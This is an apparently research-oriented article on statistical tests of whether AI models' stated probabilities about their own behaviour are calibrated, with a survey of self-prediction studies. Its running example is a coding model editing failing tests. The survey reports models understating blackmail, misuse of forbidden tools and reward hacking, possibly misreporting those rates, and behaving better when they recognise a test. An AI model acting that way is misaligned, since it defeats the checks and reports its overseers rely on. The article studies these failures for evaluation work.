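Money grows fastest in the long run when the bet matches the true rate. Betting on the observed rate of 35% would have given the highest score, 94, whose reciprocal is the Chernoff bound of 0.011. The developer can't choose 35% after seeing the results, but can divide the money among several rates beforehand. Splitting it equally among 20%, 30% and 50% gives a final score of 50, the average of the three bets' scores.

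Spreading the money evenly over all rates from 0% to 100% gives a score of 24, still enough to reject. This is the same as betting before each run on (r + 1)/(n + 2), Dawid's updating rule, so the bets adjust to the outcomes. Arnold and colleagues likewise fit each new bet to past data. The bets may use earlier outcomes and predictions, but not information that the predicting instance lacked, such as a change of model version, because conditional calibration doesn't require predictions to account for such information.

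A score of zero is permanent, because there is no money left to bet. To show that 10% is too high, the developer could bet on 0%, which multiplies the money by 1.11 after each run without an edit. The score passes 20 after 29 such runs, the same number that the exact test needs, but a single edit reduces it to zero. With a bet on 3%, the score takes 40 runs without an edit to pass 20, but it can recover from an occasional edit. Arnold and colleagues avoid zeros by holding back part of the money at each step, and a larger share early on.

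If the stated probabilities vary widely, the right bet may depend on the stated probability, since a model's predictions can be too low at 10% and too high at 90%. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) combines e-values with isotonic regression for yes/no predictions. An idealised version of the test has power against essentially every kind of miscalibration.

A test that can be stopped at any time usually has less power. If the true rate is 35% and the runs are independent, the bet on 30% has a 78% chance of reaching 20 within 20 runs, while the exact test has an 88% chance of rejecting a steady 10%. But the betting test often finishes early, with a 61% chance of rejecting within 14 runs. It is also stricter than 20 runs require, with a false rejection rate of only 2.1%, because its guarantee covers an unlimited number of runs.

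In simulations with 360 forecasts, Arnold and colleagues found that e-values had similar power to established tests when testing stopped at the first rejection, but less power when only the final score was used. A developer who is certain to do exactly 20 runs against a constant prediction is therefore better off using the exact test.

### Delayed outcomes

If each run takes a day, the developer may want to start the next one before the last has finished. The model then has to predict each run before it knows how the previous one turned out, so its prediction for run 3 only has to be right given the result of run 1. If runs 2 and 3 are correlated, an edit in run 2 can raise the chance of an edit in run 3 above the stated probability. The bet on run 3 is then no longer fair given run 2, and the product of all the multipliers may average more than 1.

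Arnold and colleagues handle delayed outcomes by dividing the runs into streams. With a delay of one run, the odd-numbered runs form one stream and the even-numbered runs another, so every earlier outcome in a stream is available before the model makes its next prediction in that stream. The developer multiplies within each stream and averages the products across streams. In general, if each prediction comes h runs before its outcome, there are h streams.

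In the example with edits in runs 2, 3, 5, 9, 12, 15 and 19, the odd stream has five edits in ten runs and the even stream has two. Betting on 30% against a steady prediction of 10% gives a final score of 69 for the odd stream and 1.2 for the even stream, an average of 35. If the developer had planned to stop after 20 runs, that average would be enough to reject the prediction.

Stopping early is harder to justify. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel explain in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) that Ville's inequality applies to each stream but not to their average, because the streams don't share the same information at each moment. One remedy they describe is to average the highest score each stream has reached and divide the result by e × ln(h), which is 1.88 for two streams (h = 2). Another is to multiply the current average by the smallest multiplier that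 any pending bet could produce, here 7/9. For delayed forecasts, *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) instead tests each stream separately and divides the permitted error probability among them.

If the developer wants to stop after run 19, with run 20 still in progress, the three methods give:

| Method | Score | Needed to reject at 5% |
|---|---|---|
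| Average of highest scores, divided by 1.88 | 19.2 | 20 |
| Current average times 7/9 | 27.5 | 20 |
| Highest score in either stream | 69 | 40 |

The second method does well here because the bet on 30% never loses much on a single run. If the bet could lose nearly everything, the correction would wipe out the score. Arnold and colleagues and Grob and colleagues both warn that the correction can be very conservative.

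The test loses more power when the delay between prediction and outcome is longer. Grob and colleagues tested monthly inflation forecasts made 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. At 12 months there are 12 streams, and the divisor in the first method is 6.8. When they test forecasts by rank, they also place no real bet on the first ten outcomes in each stream, because they need that data to set later bets. The euro area has at most 175 forecasts, which leaves five bets or fewer per stream at 12 months. A developer who can wait for each outcome before asking for the next prediction avoids these losses.

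### A prediction made only once

In the running example, the model states 10% before the first run and never learns any outcomes, which is the longest possible delay. Each run forms its own stream, so the developer can only average the 20 single-run scores unless there is separate evidence that the runs are independent.

The score of 83 is therefore not valid for a single prediction about correlated runs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model edits the test in every run of a batch, and otherwise it never does. A prediction of 10% is then correct for each run, but in one batch out of ten the model edits the test in all of the first three runs and the product reaches 27. The statistical test would falsely reject the prediction 10% of the time instead of at most 5%. After 20 runs, the product would average about 350 million instead of 1.

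The average of a set of e-values remains valid however they are correlated, for the same reason that Markov's bound does. Vovk and Wang prove that, when nothing is known about the dependence, any other method of combining e-values that treats them all alike can give a larger score than the average only when its own score is 1 or less, which provides no evidence.

The best single-run score to average is y/p, which is 10 for an edit and 0 otherwise. Seven edits in 20 runs give an average of 70/20, or 3.5, and the reciprocal is 0.286, which is Markov's bound again. This score is the bet on 100% from the earlier table. When scores are multiplied, one run without an edit makes the whole product zero, but in an average that run loses only its own twentieth of the stake. Averaging the more cautious bets on 30% gives only 1.6.

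## What have tests of self-prediction found in current models?

Recent models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. When they get only a description of a situation, their predictions barely correlate with how often they act in a given way, and they usually understate harmful behaviour. Their predictions improve when they see the exact test items, but asking them how AI agents in general would behave then predicts their behaviour just as well. Most studies check only whether predictions correlate with behaviour. Few test whether a stated probability differs from the observed rate by more than chance would explain, although some publish enough figures for readers to do so.

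### Nine kinds of behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves*, which Blandfort and Pawar released in September 2026, is the broadest study. It tests six smaller models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off, making twelve entries from six labs. Seven of its nine evaluations measure demographic bias, exam knowledge, sycophancy, lying under pressure, use of forbidden tools, harmful acts such as blackmail, and reward hacking (here, picking an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points). The other two cover an airline's booking agent, which can break the airline's rules or hand the customer over to a human.

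Each evaluation has between 7 and 33 test conditions, and each condition has its own measured rate. For sycophancy, a condition is one of 23 exam subjects, and the rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. The model predicts the rate for each condition, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A constant prediction scores zero. These are the averages over all usable pairs of a model and an evaluation:

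| Information given | Whose behaviour the question is about | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 |
| The same rates, given to Claude Sonnet 4 | The model under test | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | 0.24 |
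| The exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, given to the other models | Each of those models itself, averaged | 0.35 |
| Measured rates of the other models, with no question asked | | 0.53 |

Other ways of asking helped only a little. When models had to choose which of two described situations made the behaviour more likely, the correlation rose to 0.22, but these choices only rank situations and don't give probabilities. The researchers also tried a technique from surveys on sensitive topics, in which the model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would show. The rate of the sensitive behaviour can be estimated by comparing the counts for lists with and without it, so the model never has to admit to it directly. On the four evaluations where they tried this, the correlation was 0.00.

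Measurement noise could in principle explain low correlations, since some rates rest on few runs. The airline agent has eight runs per task, each misuse scenario has six, and each blackmail-type condition has 20. For exam knowledge, each rate comes from 20 different questions. Blandfort and Pawar therefore calculate a noise ceiling for each pair of a model and an evaluation. They simulate every measured rate twice, with the same number of runs as the original, and correlate the two simulated sets across conditions. The average correlation over 300 repetitions is the reliability, and its square root is the ceiling. With a reliability of 0.64, for example, a perfect predictor would be expected to reach a correlation of only 0.8.

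Predictions from the exact items reached 27% of the ceiling in the median case, so noise does not explain most of the shortfall. The ceilings are probably a little too high, because the simulation adds noise to measured rates that already contain some. If noise and real differences contributed equally to the variance of the measured rates, the true ceiling would be 0.71 and the simulated one 0.82. The simulation also treats the runs behind each rate as independent, although some share a question template.

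### Knowledge of itself or of AI agents

A model's predictions about itself can correlate with its behaviour even if it has no special information about itself, because some situations make the behaviour more likely in almost every model. The generic question controls for this by giving the model the same information but asking about "capable AI agents in general". With the exact items, the correlation with the model's behaviour was 0.03 lower for its predictions about itself than for its generic predictions (95% interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher).

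The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35. Part of that advantage may come from averaging, which removes errors peculiar to one model. A fairer comparison scores a single model's answers against its own behaviour and against the behaviour of each of the other models. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, so a model's answers matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched that of other models.

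These controls are most informative where models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

1 − (correlation with the other models' average rates / noise ceiling)²

The share was about 0.04 for exam knowledge, where the same subjects are hard for different models, so self-knowledge had almost nothing to add. It was about 0.97 for rule-breaking by the airline agent, but that evaluation is one of the weakest tests of prediction. It has only seven test conditions, and two unrelated sets of seven numbers have a correlation beyond ±0.3 about half the time. The model also sees only the opening of each conversation and has to guess the rest.

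A model's predictions may still contain some information specific to that model. After the researchers controlled for the other models' average behaviour, predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the measured rates (interval 0.05 to 0.20). This correlation need not come from self-knowledge, because a model can also interpret an item in a way that the other models' behaviour doesn't reflect.

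The researchers fixed their main claims before they scored the final test data. Of 13 planned outcomes, nine held, one held partly and three failed. One of the failures concerned models' apparent advantage in predicting themselves, which was 0.21 on tool misuse and 0.17 on exam knowledge in the development data, but −0.11 and 0.03 in the test data.

The frontier models' self-reports were no better than the smaller models' on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison. The difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. All the study's intervals come from resampling model-evaluation pairs as if they were independent. But many pairs share a model or an evaluation, and the nine evaluations come from only six sources. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow for conclusions about other behaviours.

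### How far the stated rates are off

The study also found that models' predicted rates were too low on average, by 19 percentage points when the models saw only a description and by 9 points when they saw the exact items. The gap was largest for misuse of forbidden tools, at 42 points. Every model predicted a rate of about 0% for this behaviour, so the models in that average must have misused the tools in roughly 42% of runs.

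Part of this bias appears only when models are asked about themselves. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On exam knowledge, where a high rate is flattering, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

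Asking about AI agents in general sometimes produces a less accurate prediction than asking about the model itself. For reward hacking, predictions based on a description were 2 points too low for the model itself and 31 points too high for AI agents in general. When given the exact items, models overestimated by 15 points how often they would lie under pressure.

The averages also leave out some correct predictions. A correlation is undefined when a model behaves the same way in every condition, so the researchers dropped nine pairs in which the model never showed the behaviour. Three of these were for tool misuse, where a stated rate of 0% was correct. Counting those three as zero errors would reduce the average understatement from 42 points to a little over 30. For the blackmail-type scenarios, doing the same with the five of twelve entries that showed no harmful behaviour would reduce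 it from 33 points to about 20.

These figures are averages and don't test individual predictions, but some individual predictions can be tested with little calculation. In the blackmail-type scenarios, models stated 0% almost everywhere, even when shown the full scenario, while measured rates reached 85%. Suppose a model states 0% for a condition in which it acts harmfully in 17 of 20 runs. Even if the 0% was rounded down from 0.5%, the expected number of harmful runs is only 0.1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of 17 or more harmful runs is then at most 0.1/17, or about 0.006, however the runs are correlated, so the developer can reject the prediction.

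### Predicting the response to a prompt

Zeng and colleagues ask narrower questions in a study from August 2026. They give the model nine tasks, which include predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer, which of three edits is most likely to do so, how often a feature will appear in its output, and what the whole output will be. The prompts come from four datasets on mathematics, coding, safety and fairness. Each of five rounds uses 25 examples from each dataset.

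Every prediction gets a score from 0 to 1. For a probability, the score is 1 minus the squared error. A model's skill is its average score minus the score of a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer. Without this subtraction, a model whose answer changes after only 5% of edits could score 0.95 by always predicting "no change".

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of the 18 models, at 0.147. Zeng and colleagues describe this as far from the maximum of 1, but no model could reach 1 on most of the tasks, because skill can't exceed 1 minus the simple rule's score. For probabilities, the rule is to state the model's average rate every time. Its squared error is the variance of the rates, which is at most 0.25, so skill is also at most 0.25. Measuring each rate with a single run adds noise, which lowers the limit further.

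Six frontier models had an average raw score of 0.767 when they predicted how often a feature would appear in their output, which is still unimpressive because always answering 50% would score at least 0.75. The score is one minus the squared error, and the squared error of a 50% answer can't exceed 0.25.

Like the Brier score, a skill score doesn't show whether stated probabilities are too high or too low. The confidence intervals reflect differences between the five rounds, which all draw on the same four datasets, so they don't show how much the results would change with other datasets.

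### Testing the 92% example

Individual examples from the study can be tested for calibration. In the one described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 stated a 92% chance that its code would call a function from a certain list, but only one of five programs did. The question asked explicitly about repeated samples of one prompt, so the 92% is a rate per run. If it were right and the runs were independent, the chance of at most one such program would be

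0.08⁵ + 5 × 0.92 × 0.08⁴ ≈ 0.0002

The developer can calculate a bound without assuming anything about correlation by counting the programs that did not call a listed function. The expected number is 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 and the observed number is 4, so by Markov's inequality the probability of a count at least this high is at most 0.4/4 = 0.10. More runs could not bring the bound below 0.08.

| Assumption about the five runs | Chance of at most one call if the 92% is right |
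|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0002 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| None | at most 0.10 |

The correlation between runs would have to be about 0.6 to raise the beta-binomial p-value to 5%. Fresh runs of one prompt are usually close to independent, so correlation is unlikely to explain the gap.

A bigger concern is that Zeng and colleagues chose the example because it shows a failure, and a search through many predictions will turn up some extreme results by chance. If they had looked through 100 predictions, the Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value to 0.02, and with 500 it would be 0.10. The example therefore illustrates a miscalibrated prediction but provides little evidence of how common such predictions are. With only five runs, the true rate of the behaviour in the example is also very uncertain, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.5%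 to 72%.

Yes-or-no predictions allow a weaker test, because a "no" implies only a probability below 50%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that a misleading note would not change their answer to an arithmetic problem about two people's combined weight. The note changed the answer in 9 of 10 runs for GPT-5.5 and in all 10 for Gemini. Even when tested against a probability of 50%, these results have p-values of 0.011 and 0.001. Claude Opus 4.7 also answered "no", and its answer changed in 3 of 10 runs. The benchmark counts that prediction as correct because it compares only the most common answers.

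### Privileged access and the effects of training

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues reported evidence that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. They trained models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second word of the response. They then trained a second model on the first model's behaviour and checked whether the first model predicted itself better than the second one did. If it did, that would suggest the first model uses information that its past behaviour doesn't reveal.

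Later work has not consistently found this advantage. When Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict how often an edit would change an answer, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. A self-prediction advantage did appear in the comparison between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The predicting model's general ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether it was predicting its own behaviour.

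Blandfort and Pawar repeated the 2024 style of training with 30,000 examples. It greatly improved predictions about single responses, but did almost nothing for predictions of rates from a description:

| Model | Accuracy on single responses, before and after | Correlation with measured rates, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46%, 74% | 0.18, 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34%, 70% | 0.13, 0.20 |
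| Gemma-4-31B | 53%, 65% | 0.03, −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62%, 71% | 0.02, 0.04 |

Their tentative explanation is that the computation that produces a response already contains the response's properties, so training only has to connect them to the answer. If this is right, success at predicting the next response is no evidence that a model can predict how often it will edit failing tests, because no single computation contains a rate across many situations.

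They also trained four models directly on measured rates of how often each model answers yes to families of questions. The models then predicted how much their answers depend on whether "yes" or "no" affirms a behaviour. On 40 new categories, the correlation between these predictions and the models' measured behaviour after training rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama-3.3-70B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Training also changed the behaviour itself, so some of the learned answers described the model as it was before training. The gains did not carry over consistently to the nine evaluations.

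The training method may matter. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward accurate predictions, and average skill rose for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Training on one kind of question often improved predictions on others. Zeng and colleagues also tried training on example answers, the method Blandfort and Pawar used, and again it did not transfer reliably. But all these questions concern responses to particular prompts, so the transfer doesn't show that reinforcement learning would improve predictions about a class of situations.

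Some evidence for limited self-knowledge doesn't depend on what models state about themselves. In one of two games that Ackerman (2025) devised for *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, the model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, so it gains by handing over the questions it would get wrong. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation between these choices and whether the model had earlier answered correctly was at most 0.3 after controls for visible signs of difficulty.

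In the other game, the model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and must give a different one without seeing the first. In a control version, it is told that the answer was lost in transmission. Some recent models changed their answers more often in the first version, as they would if they could tell what they had answered before. The effects were modest, and Ackerman could rule out the alternative explanations he tested, but only for OpenAI's GPT models. The models don't state probabilities in either game, so the games can't test calibration.

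### When questionnaires predict behaviour

Questionnaires can't test calibration either, because strong agreement with a statement like "I tend to be cautious" doesn't correspond to any particular rate of cautious behaviour. Researchers can only check whether higher scores go with more of the behaviour.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements about four traits into realistic scenarios for 25 models. Although the scenarios closely matched the statements, a model's questionnaire score often failed to predict how its behaviour ranked against that of the other models.

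Contreras (2026) suspected that human personality tests measure the wrong traits in language models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, he wrote 300 items about behaviours typical of these models, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and gave each one to 25 models 30 times. To measure behaviour, he collected 100 responses from each model, five to each of 20 prompts. Human raters scored a sample of these responses, with a median of 37 ratings per model.

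The answers to the questionnaire were very consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09 (interval −0.07 to 0.18). The correlation was −0.14 for caution, the trait on which the human ratings were most reliable. It was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, although with 25 models the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Because repeating each item 30 times does not create 30 independent models, Contreras gives the repeated runs of a model the combined weight of one observation when deriving the traits. He calculates his main intervals by resampling the 25 models.

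His results also show that the apparent accuracy of self-reports can depend on who does the rating. For a trait covering how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, questionnaire scores correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with human ratings. A developer who used only model graders could conclude that the self-reports were fairly accurate.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which self-reports do predict behaviour. They asked 11 models about specific behaviours, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game, and compared these self-reports with ones about the Big Five, a standard set of broad human personality traits. The models answered the questionnaire either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. The researchers calculated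 each correlation between self-report and behaviour within one model, across about 54 combinations of settings and instructions.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The Big Five had correlations of at most 0.07 in either arrangement, so specific questions helped. But the first column is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the questionnaire was part of the model's input during the task and could have changed the model's behaviour. This seems to have happened for sycophancy, where the self-reports were similar in both arrangements (a correlation of 0.59) but the behaviour in one was unrelated to the behaviour in the other.

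Measuring self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations is closer to how a developer would use a prediction. In that setting, self-reports remained informative mainly for honesty, and only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behaviour. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent but did not make their behaviour match what they reported.

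Kocielnik and colleagues count the negative correlation for implicit bias as support for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show more of it. But a developer who took the models' self-reports at face value would still be misled. The researchers checked their main results by using standard errors that account for clustering and by resampling whole models.

### Predicting success at a task

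Studies of whether models can predict their own success use probabilities, so they can test calibration directly. The early studies used factual questions. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Models could also learn to predict which questions they would answer correctly, but their calibration was worse on new kinds of task.

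More recent work on programming and agent tasks mostly finds overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models they tested overestimated their success. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would solve, except among the Claude models. Some models, but not all, became less overconfident after seeing their own failures, and then made better decisions about which tasks to attempt. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, so the losses came from inaccurate estimates.

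Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. Each agent attempted every task. Separate instances of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt or after seeing the finished code. Only the first is a prediction. The table shows how far the average estimate exceeded the share of tasks solved, in percentage points:

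| Model | Tasks solved | Before the attempt | After seeing the code | After looking for bugs in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 34 | 38 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 | 57 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 | 34 | 21 |

The study reports these gaps along with other calibration measures, and they can also be tested as in the earlier sections. Before attempting the tasks, Gemini gave itself an average 99% chance of success, which implies about one failure in 100 tasks, but it failed 78. If its predictions were calibrated, the probability of at least 78 failures would be no more than 1/78, or about 0.013, by Markov's inequality. This bound holds however the tasks are correlated, so the predictions are miscalibrated.

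Concluding that GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions are miscalibrated requires an assumption about how the task outcomes are related. Its predictions averaged about 69%. If the tasks were independent, its 35 successes would be more than seven standard deviations below the expected 69, but tasks from the same repository may succeed or fail together. If outcomes within a repository can be correlated in any way, Hoeffding's bound on the probability of so few successes under calibrated predictions falls below 5% only if the tasks came from at least 13 independent repositories of equal size. With no assumption about how outcomes are related, the bound on that probability is 31/65, or 0.48.

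The agents were also only slightly better than chance at telling successes from failures. Their estimates before an attempt had an area under the ROC curve of between 0.53 and 0.64, and their estimates during the work were not much more informative. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Barkan and colleagues instead saw confidence rise in the Claude Sonnet models, so the direction of change may depend on the model or on how researchers ask for the estimate.

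Looking for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates about equally for correct and incorrect code. Kaddour and colleagues found that statistically adjusting the original estimates corrected their level far better. The expected calibration error was 0.01 after the adjustment and 0.30 after the search for bugs.

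## What else could explain a failed or a passed test?

If the runs are independent, edits in seven of 20 runs refute the model's stated rate of 10%, but they don't explain the discrepancy. The model may not know how often it edits tests, or it may know and understate the rate. The developer may also have measured something other than what the model predicted. A passed test can have different explanations too, some of which don't involve self-knowledge.

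### Ignorance and misreporting

The developer can separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting by changing how much an honest answer would count against the model, while giving it the same information. If the model is hiding what it knows, at least one way of asking should get predictions that rise and fall with its actual rates across situations. If it doesn't know, new wording may raise all its predictions, but they will still be unrelated to its behaviour. The check needs several situations, because with only one, a model that answers 30% to everything could look well informed by luck.

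Blandfort and Pawar rewrote their question in slang and added that models do this sort of thing all the time. Under the standard wording, Llama 4 Maverick had predicted that it would misuse forbidden tools 0% of the time in all 23 conditions. Under the new wording, it predicted a higher rate in nine of them, and its predictions correlated with its measured rates at about 0.47. It had apparently been withholding knowledge, though this may have been knowledge of AI agents in general rather than of itself. The other models kept denying the behaviour or gave answers unrelated to it. Pressing models to admit to higher rates made the correlations worse. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their experiments can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

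A model that predicts 0% may also be saying what it thinks it should do, rather than estimating how often it will do it. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models in how many of 100 situations they would act in a certain way, 72% of the answers were exactly 0. That fell to 49% when they asked the same question about capable AI agents in general. Models often answered the question about themselves with a policy ("I would not"), but estimated a frequency for agents in general. The developer can first ask the model what it thinks it should do, and then ask how many of 20 logged runs will contain an edit. If the second answer is higher than 0% and closer to the observed rate, the original 0% was probably a statement of policy.

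### Faults in the comparison

The model may have imagined a different situation from the one the developer ran. It might picture a failing test that is obviously correct, when the real one looks badly written. If so, its predictions should fit the situations it imagined better than the ones in the runs. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions, then measured behaviour in those. For reward hacking, the correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.18 in the original test and −0.02 in the new scenarios. For rule-breaking by the airline agent, the figures were 0.47 and −0.14. The predictions fit the new scenarios better only for demographic bias (0.53 against 0.35), so this kind of mismatch doesn't explain most of the failures. For a single prediction, the simplest check is to show the model the exact task and ask again.

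The model may also recognise the test and act differently than in ordinary work, so a correct prediction of its ordinary behaviour could fail. To check for this, the developer can put the same fault into code from a real project, remove signs of a test such as toy file names, and see whether the rate changes. A wrong prediction can pass for the same reason. A model might predict that it will edit a project's tests 0% of the time, leave them alone whenever it notices it is being evaluated, and edit them in ordinary use. More runs of the same task would still give 0%. Blandfort and Pawar say that their controls can't detect this, so the frontier models that showed no harmful behaviour in some agent scenarios may have recognised that they were being tested.

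Scoring error is the easiest explanation to check. If the true rate is p, and the scorer wrongly flags a share a of clean runs and misses a share b of real edits, the expected observed rate is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

A scorer that misses nothing would have to wrongly flag 28% of clean runs to make a true rate of 10% look like 35%. Reading the logs of the seven flagged runs will show how many were flagged by mistake. The test would still reject a rate of 10% if two of the seven edits turned out to be harmless, but not if three did.

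### When a reasonable predictor is miscalibrated

A prediction can be wrong even when the predictor reasoned well from the information it had. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) asks when a failed calibration test is evidence that people are irrationally overconfident. Suppose someone is 80% confident in each of 50 answers, and only 70% are right. An observer needs two premises to conclude that the person's confidence was too high for their evidence.

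Dorst describes two conditions, Deference and Independence. Under Deference, an observer who learns only that the average confidence that would be rational for a person is 80% should be 80% confident in each of that person's answers. Under Independence, once the observer knows this average, learning whether some answers were right shouldn't change their confidence in the others. If both conditions hold, the observer should expect about 80% of a rational person's answers to be right. In Dorst's example, the observer starts by treating every rational average from 60% to 99% as equally likely. Learning that 70% of the answers were right raises the probability that the rational average was below 75% from 37.5% to 78%.

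The conclusion can reverse if the observer knows something that the predictor didn't. Suppose the observer learns that the questions were tricky, so accuracy would be 10 percentage points lower than even a rational person would expect. The same result then lowers the probability of substantial overconfidence to 22%. Similarly, the developer of a coding model may know that most models edit this particular test, which the model could not have known.

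Outcomes are not independent in Dorst's example of an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone who is about to draw one coin and toss it ten times should be 60% confident of heads on each toss, but they will get either ten heads or none. The coding model is in the same position if its 10% means a 10% chance that it always edits the test and a 90% chance that it never does.

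A well-calibrated model can seem miscalibrated if someone selects the questions after seeing the results. Everyone is overconfident on the questions they got wrong. A milder form of this selection can easily happen by accident. Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance that it will edit each of 100 failing tests, and 10% is the correct probability for all of them. The developer runs the model five times on each test, then looks closely at the tests it edited in two or more runs. There will be about eight of these, with an average observed rate of 42%. The model would seem to have badly underestimated how often it edits tests, but in fresh runs on the same eight tests, the rate would be about 10%.

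Sorting questions by difficulty has a similar effect if the answers themselves determine which questions count as hard. Dorst asked about 200 US residents which of two large cities had more people. On questions that fewer than 75% of them got right, their average confidence was 75%, but 45% of answers were correct. On the easier questions they were underconfident, with 85% confidence and 92% correct. Dorst's simulations show that a perfectly rational predictor would produce a weaker form of this pattern, which psychologists often treat as evidence of irrationality. In simulated tests where 60% of guesses happened to be right, this predictor's average confidence was 72.7%.

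The simulated gap was smaller than the real one. Dorst got closer to the real gap by adding random errors to the predictor's confidence, or by letting some people's evidence be misleading, although he tried the misleading-evidence model only after seeing the data. So the experiment doesn't establish that the participants were rational, but it does mean that a report of overconfidence "on hard tasks" needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the same runs.

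None of this makes the model's 10% prediction correct, because the developer chose the task beforehand and the calibration test measures only whether the number is right. But it does matter when the developer then infers that the model reasoned badly or was dishonest.

### People predicting their own work

People also mispredict their own choices. In *Learning about One's Self*, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019) paid participants in Munich to do up to 40 screens of a tedious computer task, such as dragging sliders to set positions, on each of two days. About five days before each work day, participants stated how likely they were to complete at least 20 screens. The main analysis covers 168 people.

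| | Stated probability | Share who did it |
|---|---|---|
| First work day | 64% | 54% |
| Second work day, predicted before the first | 61% | 44% |
| Second work day, predicted after the first | 54% | 44% |

Experience improved the predictions without fully correcting them. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann used Bayes' rule to work out how much the participants should have changed their predictions, given their initial beliefs and how well behaviour on the first day predicted behaviour on the second. People who had reached 20 screens on the first day should have put their chance of doing so on the second at 85%, and they put it at 84%. Those who had not should have said 17%, and they said 19%. Participants learned about as much as they should have from the first day, but they had started out too optimistic. Their predictions improved eight times as much as they had expected, judging by their initial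 answers.

The participants might have stated high probabilities on purpose, to give themselves a reason to work. To test this, the experimenters drew lots after each prediction to decide whether the participant's pay would depend on the prediction's accuracy. Participants whose pay depended on accuracy worked no harder than the others, so the predictions were probably honest mistakes. The experimenters also varied the work days and avoided the date of a World Cup match involving Germany, because a shared distraction would have made the participants' errors correlated.

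A developer can use feedback in a similar way, by showing the predicting instance its seven edits and asking about the next run. A model that was honest but didn't know its record should raise its prediction by roughly as much as its initial uncertainty implies. If it still states 0% or 10%, ignorance of its record no longer explains the prediction, but the model may be misreporting, stating a policy or failing to learn.

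### Predictions that change the choice

So far we have assumed that the prediction doesn't affect the behaviour. But if the model can see its prediction when it acts, it might treat a low number as a promise and edit less, or a high number might make editing seem normal and lead it to edit more. A prediction p is then calibrated only if it is a fixed point of f, meaning f(p) = p, where f(p) is the long-run rate of edits after the model states p.

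Here are two invented responses. In the first, higher predictions encourage edits, and in the second they discourage them.

| Stated probability | Rate if f(p) = 0.30 + 0.5p | Rate if f(p) = 0.40 − 0.5p |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 35% |
| 26.7% | 43.3% | 26.7% |
| 35% | 47.5% | 22.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |

Both models edit the test 35% of the time after stating 10%, so the original 20 runs don't distinguish them. If the developer reports the 35% and each model adopts it as its new prediction, both predictions are wrong again, because the first model now edits the test more often than that and the second less often. Repeating the correction moves the first model's prediction towards 60% and the second's towards 26.7%, which are the only predictions that would match each model's behaviour.

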